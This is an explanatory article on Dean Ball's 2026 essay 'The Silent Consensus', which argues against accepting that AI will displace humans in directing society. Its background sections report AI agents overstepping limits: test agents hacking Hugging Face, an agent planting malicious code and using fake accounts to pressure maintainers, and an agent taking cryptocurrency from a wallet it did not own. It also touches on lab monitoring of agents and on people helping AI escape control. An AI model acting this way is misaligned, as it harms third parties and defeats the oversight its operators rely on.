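# Dean Ball's essay "The Silent Consensus"

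## Who wrote "The Silent Consensus", and in what setting?

*The Silent Consensus* (2026) is an essay on artificial intelligence and political power by Dean W. Ball, who heads a small policy team at OpenAI. Ball claims that the AI industry has quietly accepted a future in which machines replace people in directing society, and argues that people can and should refuse it.

"Silent consensus" is Ball's name for the industry's unspoken belief that this displacement is inevitable. He wants to keep human primacy, the condition in which people and the institutions they run (companies, courts, agencies, legislatures) direct public and economic affairs.

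A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps with little human direction. It may search files, write and run code, read the results and try again until the job is finished. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best human abilities across nearly all intellectual work. Ball expects superintelligence to arrive. Before he joined OpenAI, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that some form of it was very likely to come in under 20 years. He disagrees with the political conclusion that others draw from that forecast.

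### From the White House to OpenAI

The Hidden Forces podcast's biography of Ball lists a research fellowship at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a policy fellowship at Fathom, an AI governance non-profit. He then advised the National Science Foundation on AI strategy and held a senior post on AI policy in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. After leaving government, he became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

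Ball worked in the White House on America's AI Action Plan, a policy document that the Trump administration issued in July 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) credits him as a co-author. The show notes to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a long podcast interview from June 2026, call him the plan's primary staff drafter. In that interview, Ball said the plan read more like three dozen separate objectives than one strategy, and estimated that 30 to 40 percent of his own mental list of follow-up work was done after eleven months. He also faulted senior officials for departing from the plan's spirit, above all when they imposed global export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice.

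Ball's concern with power, which drives the essay, predates his job at OpenAI. On the same podcast, he argued against a government monopoly on frontier AI under any president. He said he would have resigned if he had still been in the administration when the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He also told Wiblin that dangerous imbalances of power could follow if AI companies reached market values of $50 trillion.

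Ball also writes a newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, where in the first weeks of 2026 he covered coding agents, the patchwork of state AI laws, AI and children, and the automation of AI research. He announced in the newsletter, in *That Untravell'd World* (2026), that he would join OpenAI on 6 July and remain a nonresident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Axios reported the news the same day, 18 June, in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). It described Ball as a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government, and the hire as a gain for a company that had already proved more skilled in Washington than its competitors.

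Ball told Cognitive Revolution that he joined a frontier lab because the labs have become a new centre of political and economic power, and he could not think clearly about them from outside. He compared their rise to the birth of modern finance in the Dutch Republic and Britain. Part of his reason was that labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, and he expects the most consequential decisions to fall in that period, including decisions about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Rules that take effect only when a company releases a model would come too late to govern those decisions. The job lets Ball see things that few outside writers can, and it also makes him an employee of a leading company in the industry whose outlook he criticises.

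### The Strategic Futures team and its blog

Ball's team at OpenAI is called Strategic Futures. OpenAI's job advertisement *Program Manager, Strategic Futures* describes it as a small research and writing group that operates "like an internal think tank". Its members are to work out which long-term outcomes would be desirable and which choices would make them more likely, drawing on law, economics, political science and history as well as technology.

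*Dean Ball*, a profile by the watchdog Revolving Door Project, quotes Ball as saying that his Strategic Futures team will cover both public policy, such as proposals for legislation, and governance inside the lab. According to the profile, the team reports to OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Ball told Cognitive Revolution that lobbying belongs to the company's Global Affairs group under Chris Lehane, while his own team would work closely with technical staff and look six to twelve months ahead. The separation looks less clear from outside, since OpenAI lists the Strategic Futures vacancy under "Global Affairs".

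On 20 August 2026 the team opened a blog, Intelligence Age, where its horizon is much longer than a year. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) wrote that the team exists to answer how to restructure a free society so that it can absorb transformative AI and still preserve individual rights and agency. He treated this as a question about concentration of power, in which one actor or a few can dominate everyone else, and called such concentration the largest and most serious category of risk in the long run. One of the team's working principles, that human institutions should keep primacy in directing world affairs, anticipates the essay. According to a closing note, the team had renamed the blog to avoid confusion with the AI Futures Project, an unrelated non-profit.

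Posts on Intelligence Age express their authors' views, as Ball said in the launch post. In the author's note above *The Silent Consensus*, he likewise wrote that the essay does not necessarily represent the views of OpenAI or any of its other employees. Ball had asked for this kind of freedom. Cognitive Revolution reported that he would still be free to write publicly about AI policy after joining OpenAI, and that the company had not asked to review the interview before its release.

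OpenAI published its own position, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, twelve days after the essay, under the names of Sam Altman, its chief executive, Greg Brockman, its president, and OpenAI itself. In it, the company describes human control as a core belief and a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The statement's aim is close to Ball's, but because of the disclaimer, his essay commits OpenAI to nothing. Still, OpenAI employs Ball and publishes the blog on its own website, so the essay is hardly an outsider's view of the industry.

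### From lecture to essay

Ball first presented the argument in public on 22 October 2026, in a lecture at Harvard for the Government department's recurring Vik-Bailey Lecture Series. The main record of the lecture is a report in the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), published four days later.

The essay followed on 18 November. The blog had already published pieces on related subjects. Its index page, OpenAI's *Intelligence Age*, lists "The eternal complement" on 1 October and "The future of the firm" on 28 October, six days after the lecture.

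Ball kept the form of a talk when he adapted his lecture into the essay. It begins by thanking the audience for coming, and when Ball writes of the urgent matter "this month", he means October. But he changed some of the wording. The Harvard Crimson quoted a line from the start of the lecture about critical vulnerabilities turning up "seemingly every hour", while the corresponding sentence in the essay refers to a set of disclosures. Remarks reported only in the Crimson are therefore best attributed to the lecture rather than the essay.

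### The events the audience had in mind

Ball spoke in October 2026, an unusually bad month for computer security that some people began to call "Black October". Researchers disclosed a wave of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker make a program do something its makers did not intend. Researchers normally disclose such flaws so that the software's maintainers can write a patch and users can install it.

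Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, singled out two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. Researchers had used AI models to help find the flaws, which were about a decade old. On 21 October, the day before Ball's lecture, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had not yet seen anyone exploit them. By the following Monday it had added them to its catalogue of flaws under active attack and given civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems.

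The Columbia computer scientist Junfeng Yang told Lake that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit, while defence has not sped up. Somebody still has to test each patch and install it on every affected machine. Yang thought the imbalance might be temporary, because AI could eventually apply patches too.

Ball uses the name "Black October" for the vulnerability disclosures, which he presents as part of an urgent effort to strengthen software before attackers can exploit it. Lake uses it for all of the month's incidents, including attacks by hackers who had AI tools and some failures caused by human error. The narrower sense suits Ball's purpose because he treats the search for vulnerabilities as the first of many dual-use capabilities, meaning ones that help both defenders and attackers, and expects each new one to set off its own scramble. In the lecture, The Harvard Crimson reported,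 he predicted that incidents would grow worse in severity, scale and speed, and that much of the governance of frontier AI would take shape in a state of crisis. He then set the emergencies aside, since his subject was where society is heading over the longer run.

The other background event happened in July. According to The Harvard Crimson, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and exposed its internal infrastructure. In the blog's launch post, Ball concluded that agents can go beyond their assigned tasks and build on one another's discoveries in ways their operators neither foresaw nor authorised. The weekly round-up *AI 183 pre post mortem* noted that OpenAI has since published a post-mortem, with partial outside analysis from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

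The Hugging Face incident is more relevant to the essay than the PHP flaws because the agents themselves overstepped, whereas human researchers directed the search that found the flaws. The agents also belonged to Ball's employer, which he had joined that same month.

### What AI agents could do by November 2026

By the time the essay appeared, agents could carry a difficult task through many steps, work in large groups, and improvise when something blocked them. Much of the clearest evidence comes from security. The Harvard Crimson reported that one hacker had used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites. Lake described a July test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could not solve a challenge within the rules. The agent tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated open-source project, then used fake accounts to press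 the maintainers to accept it. They refused, and the institute said no real-world harm followed. An OpenAI research agent took cryptocurrency from a wallet it did not own to pay the fees for a coding task, although the tokens came from a test network and had little value. Everyday use had also spread. Ball told Cognitive Revolution that the popularity of coding agents had surprised him, and mentioned a community of homeschooling mothers who use them. He had also seen Anthropic's Fable model take apart a 70-page expert rebuttal in a regulatory proceeding he was involved in.

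People can disagree about how much autonomy these episodes reveal. Joseph Steinberg, a security consultant whom Lake interviewed, thinks many of them are easy to avoid. He says developers should test models on machines with no internet connection, and the owners of an AI that hacks should be criminally liable. The UK institute has since said that it will run such tests offline until it has stronger controls. Better containment would prevent some of the damage, but it would not make the agents less capable, and their capability is the starting point of the silent consensus.

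Progress had not slowed by the week the essay was published. In *AI #195*, a newsletter dated the day after the essay, Mowshowitz (2026) listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and a further rise in cyber incidents. He thought superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if the trends continued and nobody slowed down, but added that they might not. OpenAI's public timetable, which the host of Cognitive Revolution cited in June, was somewhat slower, with an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher in March 2028.

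## What does the essay argue, step by step?

Ball starts with how policymakers deal with AI, turns to what the AI industry believes, and finishes with what he wants people to do about it. In order, he claims that:

1. Policymakers will write much of AI policy in the middle of emergencies. This is a forecast.
2. Society lacks a positive vision of its future institutions. This is partly an observation and partly a judgement about what deserves attention.
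3. The industry expects AI to surpass people, and so to run companies and governments better than they can. This is a claim about other people's beliefs.
4. People in the industry accept that future because it seems inevitable to them, whether or not they like it. This is a claim about their reasons.
5. People should not give up human primacy. This is a moral claim.
6. Believers in the silent consensus overestimated how fast AI would displace people, as employment shows. This is an empirical claim.
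7. Ball may be wrong, and if companies run by AI begin to beat companies run by people, parts of liberalism may have to go. This is a conditional forecast.
8. People can use AI to enlarge their own abilities instead of surrendering control. This is a hope, with an empirical claim inside it.

Ball opens the essay with the emergencies and then turns to the longer run. His wording for the rest comes from The Harvard Crimson's report of his Harvard lecture, so it is better evidence of his argument than of the essay's phrasing. The report may also have rearranged the lecture, so the order of the middle claims is less certain than their content.

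Readers can accept some of Ball's claims without accepting the others. They might think he has misread the job market but still share his wish to keep people in charge, or accept every factual claim he makes and still prefer to let machines govern.

### From emergencies to a missing vision

The essay opens with an emergency, October's wave of software flaws, which Ball says frontier AI systems found in some of the internet's core infrastructure. He expects the scrambles to respond to later AI abilities to overlap, and he expects policymakers to write much of AI policy during the confusion.

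The essay's opening assumes less than the lecture, which forecast steadily worse incidents, and is therefore easier to defend. Even if no new capability did more damage than the last, a steady supply of new capabilities would keep policymakers busy with the latest one. Some of the essay's wording is also milder. The Harvard Crimson quoted Ball as saying that people would build much of "frontier AI governance" in "a state of crisis", while the essay says "AI policy" and "clamor".

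Little else in the argument depends on this forecast. Governments sometimes plan ahead, and Ball worked on one such plan, America's AI Action Plan. If governments usually planned ahead, his explanation of why long-run questions get so little attention would fail, but the questions would remain.

Ball calls those questions "abstract and airy" but says they matter. At Harvard he complained that the technology industry has given far less thought to how society will function alongside AI, and said "a positive vision for our institutional future" was missing. A forecast of cured diseases or cheap energy would not fill that gap, because it leaves out who would run the courts, companies and agencies.

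Ball gave an example of the work he has in mind in the blog's launch post. He wrote that AI will change the structure of firms, much as the railway helped to produce the modern managerial corporation. He thought it difficult to reason about the future balance of power without richer ideas of what firms and government agencies might become, and he admitted that his team had many more questions than answers. A critic could fairly object that Ball has not filled the gap he complains about, especially since OpenAI's own summary of the essay promises a discussion of how people can retain control of their institutions. But his diagnosis could be right even if nobody yet has a solution.

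The lack of a vision may also be one of the causes of the silent consensus. People who have never seen a plausible account of human-run institutions in a world of superintelligence may conclude that no such institutions are possible.

### The belief and the reasons for it

The Harvard Crimson reported Ball's description of the belief in a sentence. Researchers largely agree, he said, that AI will eventually exceed human intelligence and capabilities, which would make models better suited to run companies and governing bodies. To get from there to the displacement of people takes several premises:

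- AI will exceed people in nearly all intellectual work.
- A system that exceeds people in this way will run institutions better than they do.
- Whoever can run institutions better will end up running them.

Ball accepts the prediction about intellectual work, since he expects superintelligence himself. He therefore has to resist the conclusion somewhere else.

One objection is that the premise relies on the word "better", so it is true only once someone has settled what institutions are for. Profits may give a company a fairly clear measure of success, but a government has no such measure. An AI system might raise national income and shorten hospital queues while ignoring what citizens wanted, and people who care about self-government would not call that better government.

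The inference that AI will run institutions because it can run them better is also open to doubt. A city's senior officials may know far more about running it than the mayor does, yet voters still choose the mayor. Competence is a reason to listen to someone, but many institutions deliberately withhold the final decision from their most competent person. For the more competent party to take over, something has to push the less competent one out. Competition could do this in business, as Ball concedes about AI-run companies. In government, the pressure would have to come from elsewhere. Ball suggested one source in the launch post, where he argued that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers but may soon be able to do without it.

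OpenAI, Ball's employer, wants to limit superintelligence's lead over people. That limit would stop the argument at its first premise, because the machines would never get far enough ahead. Ball's reported remarks contain no such limit, so he has the harder task of explaining how people could keep directing institutions that rely on systems more capable than themselves.

Ball's explanation of why people believe all this is more original. In the lecture he said the consensus exists because people share an intuition that it is inevitable, not "because people agree it is good". By calling this an intuition, he implies that few of them have worked through the premises above.

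*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone who fits the description, an employee of a big AI lab. He told Teslo that permanent rule by an AI was not the outcome he preferred, but he thought superintelligence could no longer be stopped, and after that "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go". Ball largely shares the expectation that superintelligence is coming, but he disputes that only one kind of society can follow it. The employee's only argument for that second belief was that he could not see an alternative. This is what one would expect if the missing vision and the sense of inevitability are connected.

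The employee was resigned to rule by an AI, but he also said it would be much better than what he feared most, which was that everyone might die. Teslo says many people in San Francisco likewise regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available. Others approve more openly. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity *should* hand control to an all-powerful AI. These examples don't establish how many people in the industry hold each view, but Ball's contrast between thinking the outcome good and thinking it inevitable is too sharp, because some people think both.

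If most insiders turned out to approve, Ball's objection to their view would still apply, but he would need different arguments to persuade them. Hearing of a workable alternative may change the minds of those who are merely resigned, but anyone who wants a benevolent AI to rule would need to hear why human control is worth more than whatever the AI could provide.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

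Ball says he detests the "sense of inevitability" in the industry. At least three different claims can produce that sense:

- **It will happen.** This is a forecast. It leaves open whether people could stop the outcome if they tried.
- **It cannot be prevented.** On this view, no choice that people could realistically make would change the outcome.
- **It should not be resisted.** This is advice about how to behave.

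A person can forecast that machines will displace people because companies are careless and governments slow, and still think that more careful companies and faster governments would prevent it. Similarly, a doctor may predict that a patient will keep smoking without believing that the patient is unable to stop. If prevention is impossible, the forecast is true, but a true forecast doesn't mean that prevention is impossible.

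The advice not to resist does not follow from the forecast either. If people can still prevent displacement, its likelihood is a reason to start working against it. Even if they could not prevent it, that would only partly support the advice, because they might still delay it or influence which systems took over and with what aims. A believer in handoverism needs neither of the other claims, since anyone who thinks machine rule is desirable already has a reason not to resist it.

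Ball rejects the advice outright. He also denies that displacement is inevitable, since he tells people they can choose to keep control. His grounds for this are weaker, because detesting a belief doesn't refute it, and he admits that he may be wrong.

Ball's forecast is more guarded than his tone suggests. The Harvard Crimson reported him as arguing that believers in the silent consensus had overestimated how *quickly* AI would displace people. One could agree with that and still expect machines to direct most institutions by 2060. Ball rejects the idea that displacement is inevitable, but in the remarks the newspaper reported, he did not predict that it won't happen. Mowshowitz summed up the essay in his newsletter as Ball being "against handing off the future to AIs", which fairly describes Ball's refusal but leaves out his forecast.

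These distinctions matter because believing an outcome is impossible can affect whether it happens. If the engineers, executives and officials best placed to design human-run institutions all think the effort is hopeless, nobody will try, and people may lose control they could have kept. In that case Ball is right to attack the mood as well as the reasoning. But a change of mood would achieve little if competition caused the displacement, because competition can push companies towards an outcome that none of their managers wants.

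### The refusal

The lecture makes its central moral claims in a series of short declarations, including "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy". "Forfeiture" means losing something through one's own act or neglect, which fits Ball's view that if machines took control, people would at least partly have given it to them.

The declarations contain no argument, but Ball had given one in the launch post in August. He wrote that no amount of scientific discovery, technological progress or economic growth would justify the loss of long-run individual autonomy that he feared. One of his team's principles is that autonomy comes before security and growth in at least some cases. Another is that human institutions should keep primacy, even if they have to evolve in ways that seem alien today. Ball would therefore accept institutions very different from today's Congress or corporations, as long as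 people still directed them.

Facts alone cannot settle whether Ball is right about this. Suppose an AI-run government reduced disease and poverty far more than any human government could. By Ball's ranking, people who gave up their long-run autonomy for it would still have chosen wrongly. Someone who judges governments mainly by the welfare they produce might gladly accept the exchange, and could add that people in desperate poverty have little autonomy to lose. Ball would presumably reply that welfare without power is insecure, because people who cannot remove a ruler cannot make it keep its promises. That reply is strong against anyone who merely hopes the AI will be benevolent but weaker against someone who is certain of it, though nobody has good grounds for such certainty.

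The ideal of human primacy also does not rule out domination by one actor or a few, which was Ball's chief worry in the launch post. If a dictator controlled an army of obedient AI systems, a human would still be in charge rather than machines, but almost everyone would have lost their freedom. Rejecting the silent consensus would not by itself prevent this. To get what he wants, Ball needs control to stay with people in general, which is a more demanding goal than keeping it away from machines.

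For a reader who does not share the value, the remaining claims are not reasons to resist, even if displacement is slower than expected and AI makes people more capable. The refusal can still be justified if every one of Ball's empirical claims is false.

### The argument from slow displacement

Ball begins his main factual argument with a thought experiment. He asked the Harvard audience to imagine describing what AI can do today to someone who held the silent consensus five or ten years ago. That person would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is now. They would also have expected human disempowerment, the loss of people's real influence over the institutions that govern their lives, to be much further along than it appears to be.

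Ball criticizes the believers' judgement about how capability turns into social change. They may have been right about the pace of the technology, or even underestimated it, but Ball argues that they would have got the consequences wrong even if they had known exactly what today's systems could do. If so, their confidence about the consequences of still more capable systems deserves less trust.

The argument has some weight, but it relies on Ball's guess about what imagined forecasters would have said. A stricter test would use predictions that real people wrote down at the time. The evidence also covers the past few years, and displacement could be slow for a long time before it became fast. An employer might keep its staff while AI systems could do only parts of their jobs, then let many of them go once the systems could do all of the work. Employment figures from the earlier period would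 then be a poor guide to the later one.

Jobs are an indirect measure of what Ball wants to protect. A well-paid employee may have no say in how a company or a country is run, while a pensioner with no job can vote, sue and stand for office. That is presumably why he mentions disempowerment separately. But in the launch post, Ball warned that people can be on their way to disempowerment while they continue to vote as before. If institutions can look the same while people lose their influence, the fact that disempowerment does not *appear* to be far along is only weak reassurance.

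If the labour-market evidence turned against Ball, he would have less reason to think that people still have time. His refusal to accept a loss of control would still stand, because it doesn't depend on whether the loss takes five years or fifty. If the evidence holds up, it helps him against the claim that displacement cannot be prevented, because delay gives people time to build the institutions he finds missing, provided they use it.

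### The concession about AI-run companies

Ball allowed that he could be wrong, and said it would count against his view if AI-run companies, in which AI systems make the management decisions regardless of who legally owns the firm, began to beat their human competitors. He warned that society may then have to give up "many foundational tenets of liberalism". By liberalism he means the broad political tradition of individual rights, private property and limited government, not the left wing of American politics.

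This is the most serious concession in the argument, because it describes how displacement could happen even if hardly anyone wanted it. A company's owners might prefer human managers, but if a rival with AI management had lower costs and made better decisions, they would have to copy it or lose customers. Each firm that switched would put more pressure on the others. The believers in the silent consensus would then have been right that machines take over and that this depends little on whether people approve.

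In the remarks that The Harvard Crimson quoted, Ball does not specify which tenets would have to go, but his August principles suggest some candidates. He wrote that collective action against AI risks should be as narrow and modest as possible, and that law should favour individuals and small organisations over centralised power. A government that wanted to keep people in charge of an economy in which AI-run companies were winning might have to ban or handicap those companies in one industry after another. It would be telling owners how to manage their own property and accepting lower output, which would be neither narrow nor modest. A government that left the market alone would respect economic liberty, but people would lose control of the economy, so a liberal has to give up something important in either case.

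Ball's concession makes competition between firms the test of his optimism, but the evidence he offers is about employment. A healthy job market would not show that he had passed this test, because AI systems could take over the management of a company that still employed thousands of people. A company could also dismiss most of its staff while a human chief executive and board stayed in charge.

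If AI-run companies did win, Ball's moral claim would still stand, but acting on it would require a much greater sacrifice. At present he can recommend human control as a choice that requires little sacrifice or is even advantageous.

### The hope of "a man expanded"

Ball ended by urging his listeners to use AI "to interrogate the world with new verve and ferocity". He said that they could become a new kind of man, "not a transhuman, but a man expanded". A transhuman is a person whom technology has altered beyond ordinary human limits, for example with brain implants. Ball imagined recognisable human beings who can understand and do more because they have better tools. He rejected the idea that people must turn themselves into something else to keep up with machines.

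Ball mixes two claims here. One is that using AI makes people more capable instead of more dependent, which researchers can study. The other is that people will choose to use it that way, but he offers more encouragement than evidence for this. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, AI might be very good at teaching people, even if most of them use it to avoid learning.

Making people more capable also may not be enough to keep institutions under human control. Suppose AI helped every citizen understand law, medicine and public finance as well as a good professional does now. Citizens would be better at supervising the people and machines that act for them. But the machines would have improved too, perhaps by more, and citizens might still be unable to check their work. For Ball's argument to hold, people must become capable enough to direct the systems they rely on, not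 just more capable than they used to be.

If this hope fails, human primacy loses its most attractive support. People would then have to keep control mainly through laws and restrictions on what machines may decide. That programme would be more defensive than the one Ball offers, and it would fit poorly with his preference for modest collective action.

A last difficulty is that some people are less free than others to make the choices Ball recommends. A student can decide alone to use AI for learning, and a retired person can decide alone to take up physics with its help. A manager who wants to keep human judgement in charge of a company has less freedom, because competitors may hand those decisions to machines and undercut it. People can follow Ball's advice individually unless keeping control puts them at a competitive disadvantage, in which case they would also need rules that bind their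 competitors.

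## Does the AI industry really hold this view?

Ball's case depends on a claim about what other people think, but he names nobody who thinks it in the remarks The Harvard Crimson quoted. The claim is true only if much of the industry expects machines to take over the direction of society and accepts this because it seems unstoppable. The public record supports only part of that. The head of Ball's company expects AI to manage businesses better than people can, and frontier labs already leave much of their research to AI agents. There is far less evidence that most insiders expect people to lose control of society, and some of those who fear it most are trying to prevent it.

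### What lab leaders have said

The plainest statements come from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In an on-stage interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on 17 October 2025, Altman said it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company run by an AI chief executive (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). Cowen assumed that he meant only parts of the company, but Altman answered, "No, the whole thing," according to an extract on Cowen's blog (Cowen 2025, *My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman*). Storyboard18 reported that Altman thought this could happen within "single-digit years" and expected AI to be able to run a whole department of OpenAI soon.

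Altman repeated the point in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that superintelligence would eventually do a chief executive's job better "than any executive, certainly me" (Angelo, 2026). He also forecast there that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them (*Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

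Altman's remarks about companies closely fit Ball's description of the consensus. He expects machines to be better managers, and he sounds keen for his own company to go first. But a chief executive normally answers to a board that can dismiss him, and the company answers to the law. An AI system could manage OpenAI while people still set its aims and kept the power to replace it. Altman wants similar limits at the level of governments, and in the New Delhi speech he called for a global oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also signed OpenAI's November statement that people must remain in control. He seems to think people can keep control of the world even if machines run companies. To count Altman as sharing the consensus, Ball would have to explain why that division cannot last.

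Altman has also mentioned obstacles and dangers. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (2025), he thinks the public's preference for a human face is one of the things holding AI back. In a speech to the UN Security Council, he warned that AI might advance too quickly for anyone to keep track of it or step in.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes AI as a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". Ball detests the word "inevitable", but Amodei applies it to a test that humanity might pass or fail. In the next sentence he writes that humanity is about to be "handed almost unimaginable power", which is nearly the opposite of losing it. An outsider who noticed only the word "inevitable" would mistake the passage for an expression of the silent consensus.

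OpenAI's policy proposals are also hard to reconcile with fatalism. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the company expects superintelligence to bring a new phase of economic and social organisation, and it argues for industrial policy where markets alone are not enough. Such advice would be useless to governments that were about to lose the power to act on it. A sceptic could answer that companies also publish policy papers to look responsible.

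### What researchers have told surveys and interviewers

Chief executives must consider investors and regulators when they speak, so the views of ordinary researchers may be a better guide. In the largest survey, conducted in autumn 2023, a research team questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question, as quoted by IFLScience, was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent.

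That number counts against Ball, because a researcher who thought displacement inevitable and regarded it as severe disempowerment should have answered close to 100 percent. Ball could reply that someone who expects a benevolent AI government might not call the result "severe", and that the question combines extinction with the loss of power, so it doesn't measure either one cleanly. He could add that the sample included many academics outside the industry and that the answers predate today's agents. These objections weaken the evidence against him, but they don't make the survey support a consensus. Critics have mostly complained that the survey overstates researchers' worry. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* warned that it may have leaned towards alarmism, in which case the typical researcher was even less worried than 5 percent suggests.

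A smaller, newer study interviewed people closer to those Ball has in mind. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left them, nine were academics, and the others came from industry or non-profits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered the automation of AI research, how companies would use the resulting systems, and the risks.

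Seventeen of the 25 participants described much the same path, in which AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of the research, and finally carry out whole research cycles alone. A professor predicted that people would then slow the work down, and that companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means". Twenty participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than lab researchers about explosive growth.

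The professor's remark is very close to the silent consensus, because he expects competition to force companies to remove people. But he was describing research inside AI companies, and a society can automate that research without handing its government over to AI. The participants also don't seem to have been resigned to the outcome. They worried most often about the concentration of power and about rapid progress behind closed doors, and almost all of them favoured making the labs more transparent. They disagreed about whether governments should set red lines, which are limits that would trigger a forceful response if a developer crossed them, but they would have had little reason to argue over which rules would help if they thought nothing could change the outcome.

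Twenty-five people cannot represent the industry, especially when 157 others did not take part. Field and colleagues recruited some participants because they had written about self-improving AI, and others through personal recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme, so the sample probably over-represents people who had already thought hard about losing control. The interviewers also gave participants a definition of "intelligence explosion" in which the process eventually "no longer requires human intervention", so some of the talk about human absence may have come from that definition.

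Technology experts outside the labs, who were asked a broader question, expected AI to become more influential but did not conclude that people must give way to it. In 2026 the Imagining the Digital Future Center canvassed 386 of them, and 82 percent said AI would play a significantly larger role in people's lives and in key functions of society within ten years. A larger role is compatible with human primacy, since electricity and contract law also shape nearly everything people do. These experts called for leaders to strengthen institutions first, much as Ball does.

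### Looking for a belief that nobody states

Ball's claim is difficult to refute because he calls the consensus silent. If insiders say that machines will take over, they confirm it. If they say nothing, that is what he predicted. If they deny it, he can suspect them of hiding what they think. Testing the claim therefore requires evidence other than what insiders say.

Surveys are poorly suited to providing one. They collect considered opinions, while Ball is describing an intuition that people may never have put into words, and answering can lead them to replace it with a more respectable view. Employees may also hesitate to tell an interviewer that their work will end human self-government. A count of individual opinions also doesn't show whether there is a consensus, which depends partly on what people think their colleagues believe. Social psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance"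 for cases in which most members of a group privately reject a view but go along with it because each assumes that the others accept it. This could be happening in the AI industry. Engineers who see their colleagues automating research at full speed might conclude that everyone has accepted the result, when many have private doubts. A useful survey would ask lab staff what they expect, whether they think anyone could prevent it, and how they think their colleagues would answer.

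Companies' conduct offers some evidence that does not depend on anyone's candour. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, gathered what labs have disclosed about the work they delegate to AI. They write for Apollo Research, a safety organisation that wants governments to demand more such disclosure. They divide AI research into three functions:

- **Doing the work.** By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 90 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.
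- **Reviewing the work.** Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.
- **Making the decisions.** People still choose the broad direction of research and approve the most consequential steps, such as releasing a model. But the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

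Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to eliminate even the last human decisions. Once machines do most of a job, the human steps limit its speed, so each step that a company automates saves more time than the one before. Anthropic has reported that Claude spends around 80 percent of the time in its working sessions waiting for a person. Keeping people in the loop slows a lab down, and the delay matters most when the lab believes that a rival could turn a short lead into a lasting one. The companies themselves expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028.

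These figures are the best evidence for Ball's diagnosis, because the labs are behaving roughly as believers in the consensus would. But a manager who dreads the outcome and fears losing to a competitor would automate just as fast as one who thinks the outcome certain. So would a manager who sees agents as ordinary tools and never thinks about society. The figures show that a few companies have handed over some of their research, mostly the more routine parts, but not why they did so.

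### Three attitudes behind one label

People who expect AI to displace human decision-makers differ on whether they want this to happen and whether they think anyone can stop it, so Ball's phrase fits some of them much better than others.

Some people would welcome a handover. Altman is eager for an AI to run his company but does not go so far as to want one to run the state. The believers in "handoverism" whom Williams criticised do want that, though no one knows how many of them there are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses why somebody might deliberately help an AI system escape control. It mentions people who believe that less human control would be desirable and others who might want to lift restrictions on AI for ethical reasons, partly because they have become attached to it. It says that how common these motives are is highly uncertain. Ball's consensus does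 not rest on approval, so these people fall outside his definition even when they make the same forecast.

Others are frightened, and they have been the loudest in 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned in September and publicly attacked both companies for "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backing up the warning: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay saying that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'*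 (The AI Downside, 2026) pointed out that, on the same day as the essay, OpenAI boasted that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every human day.

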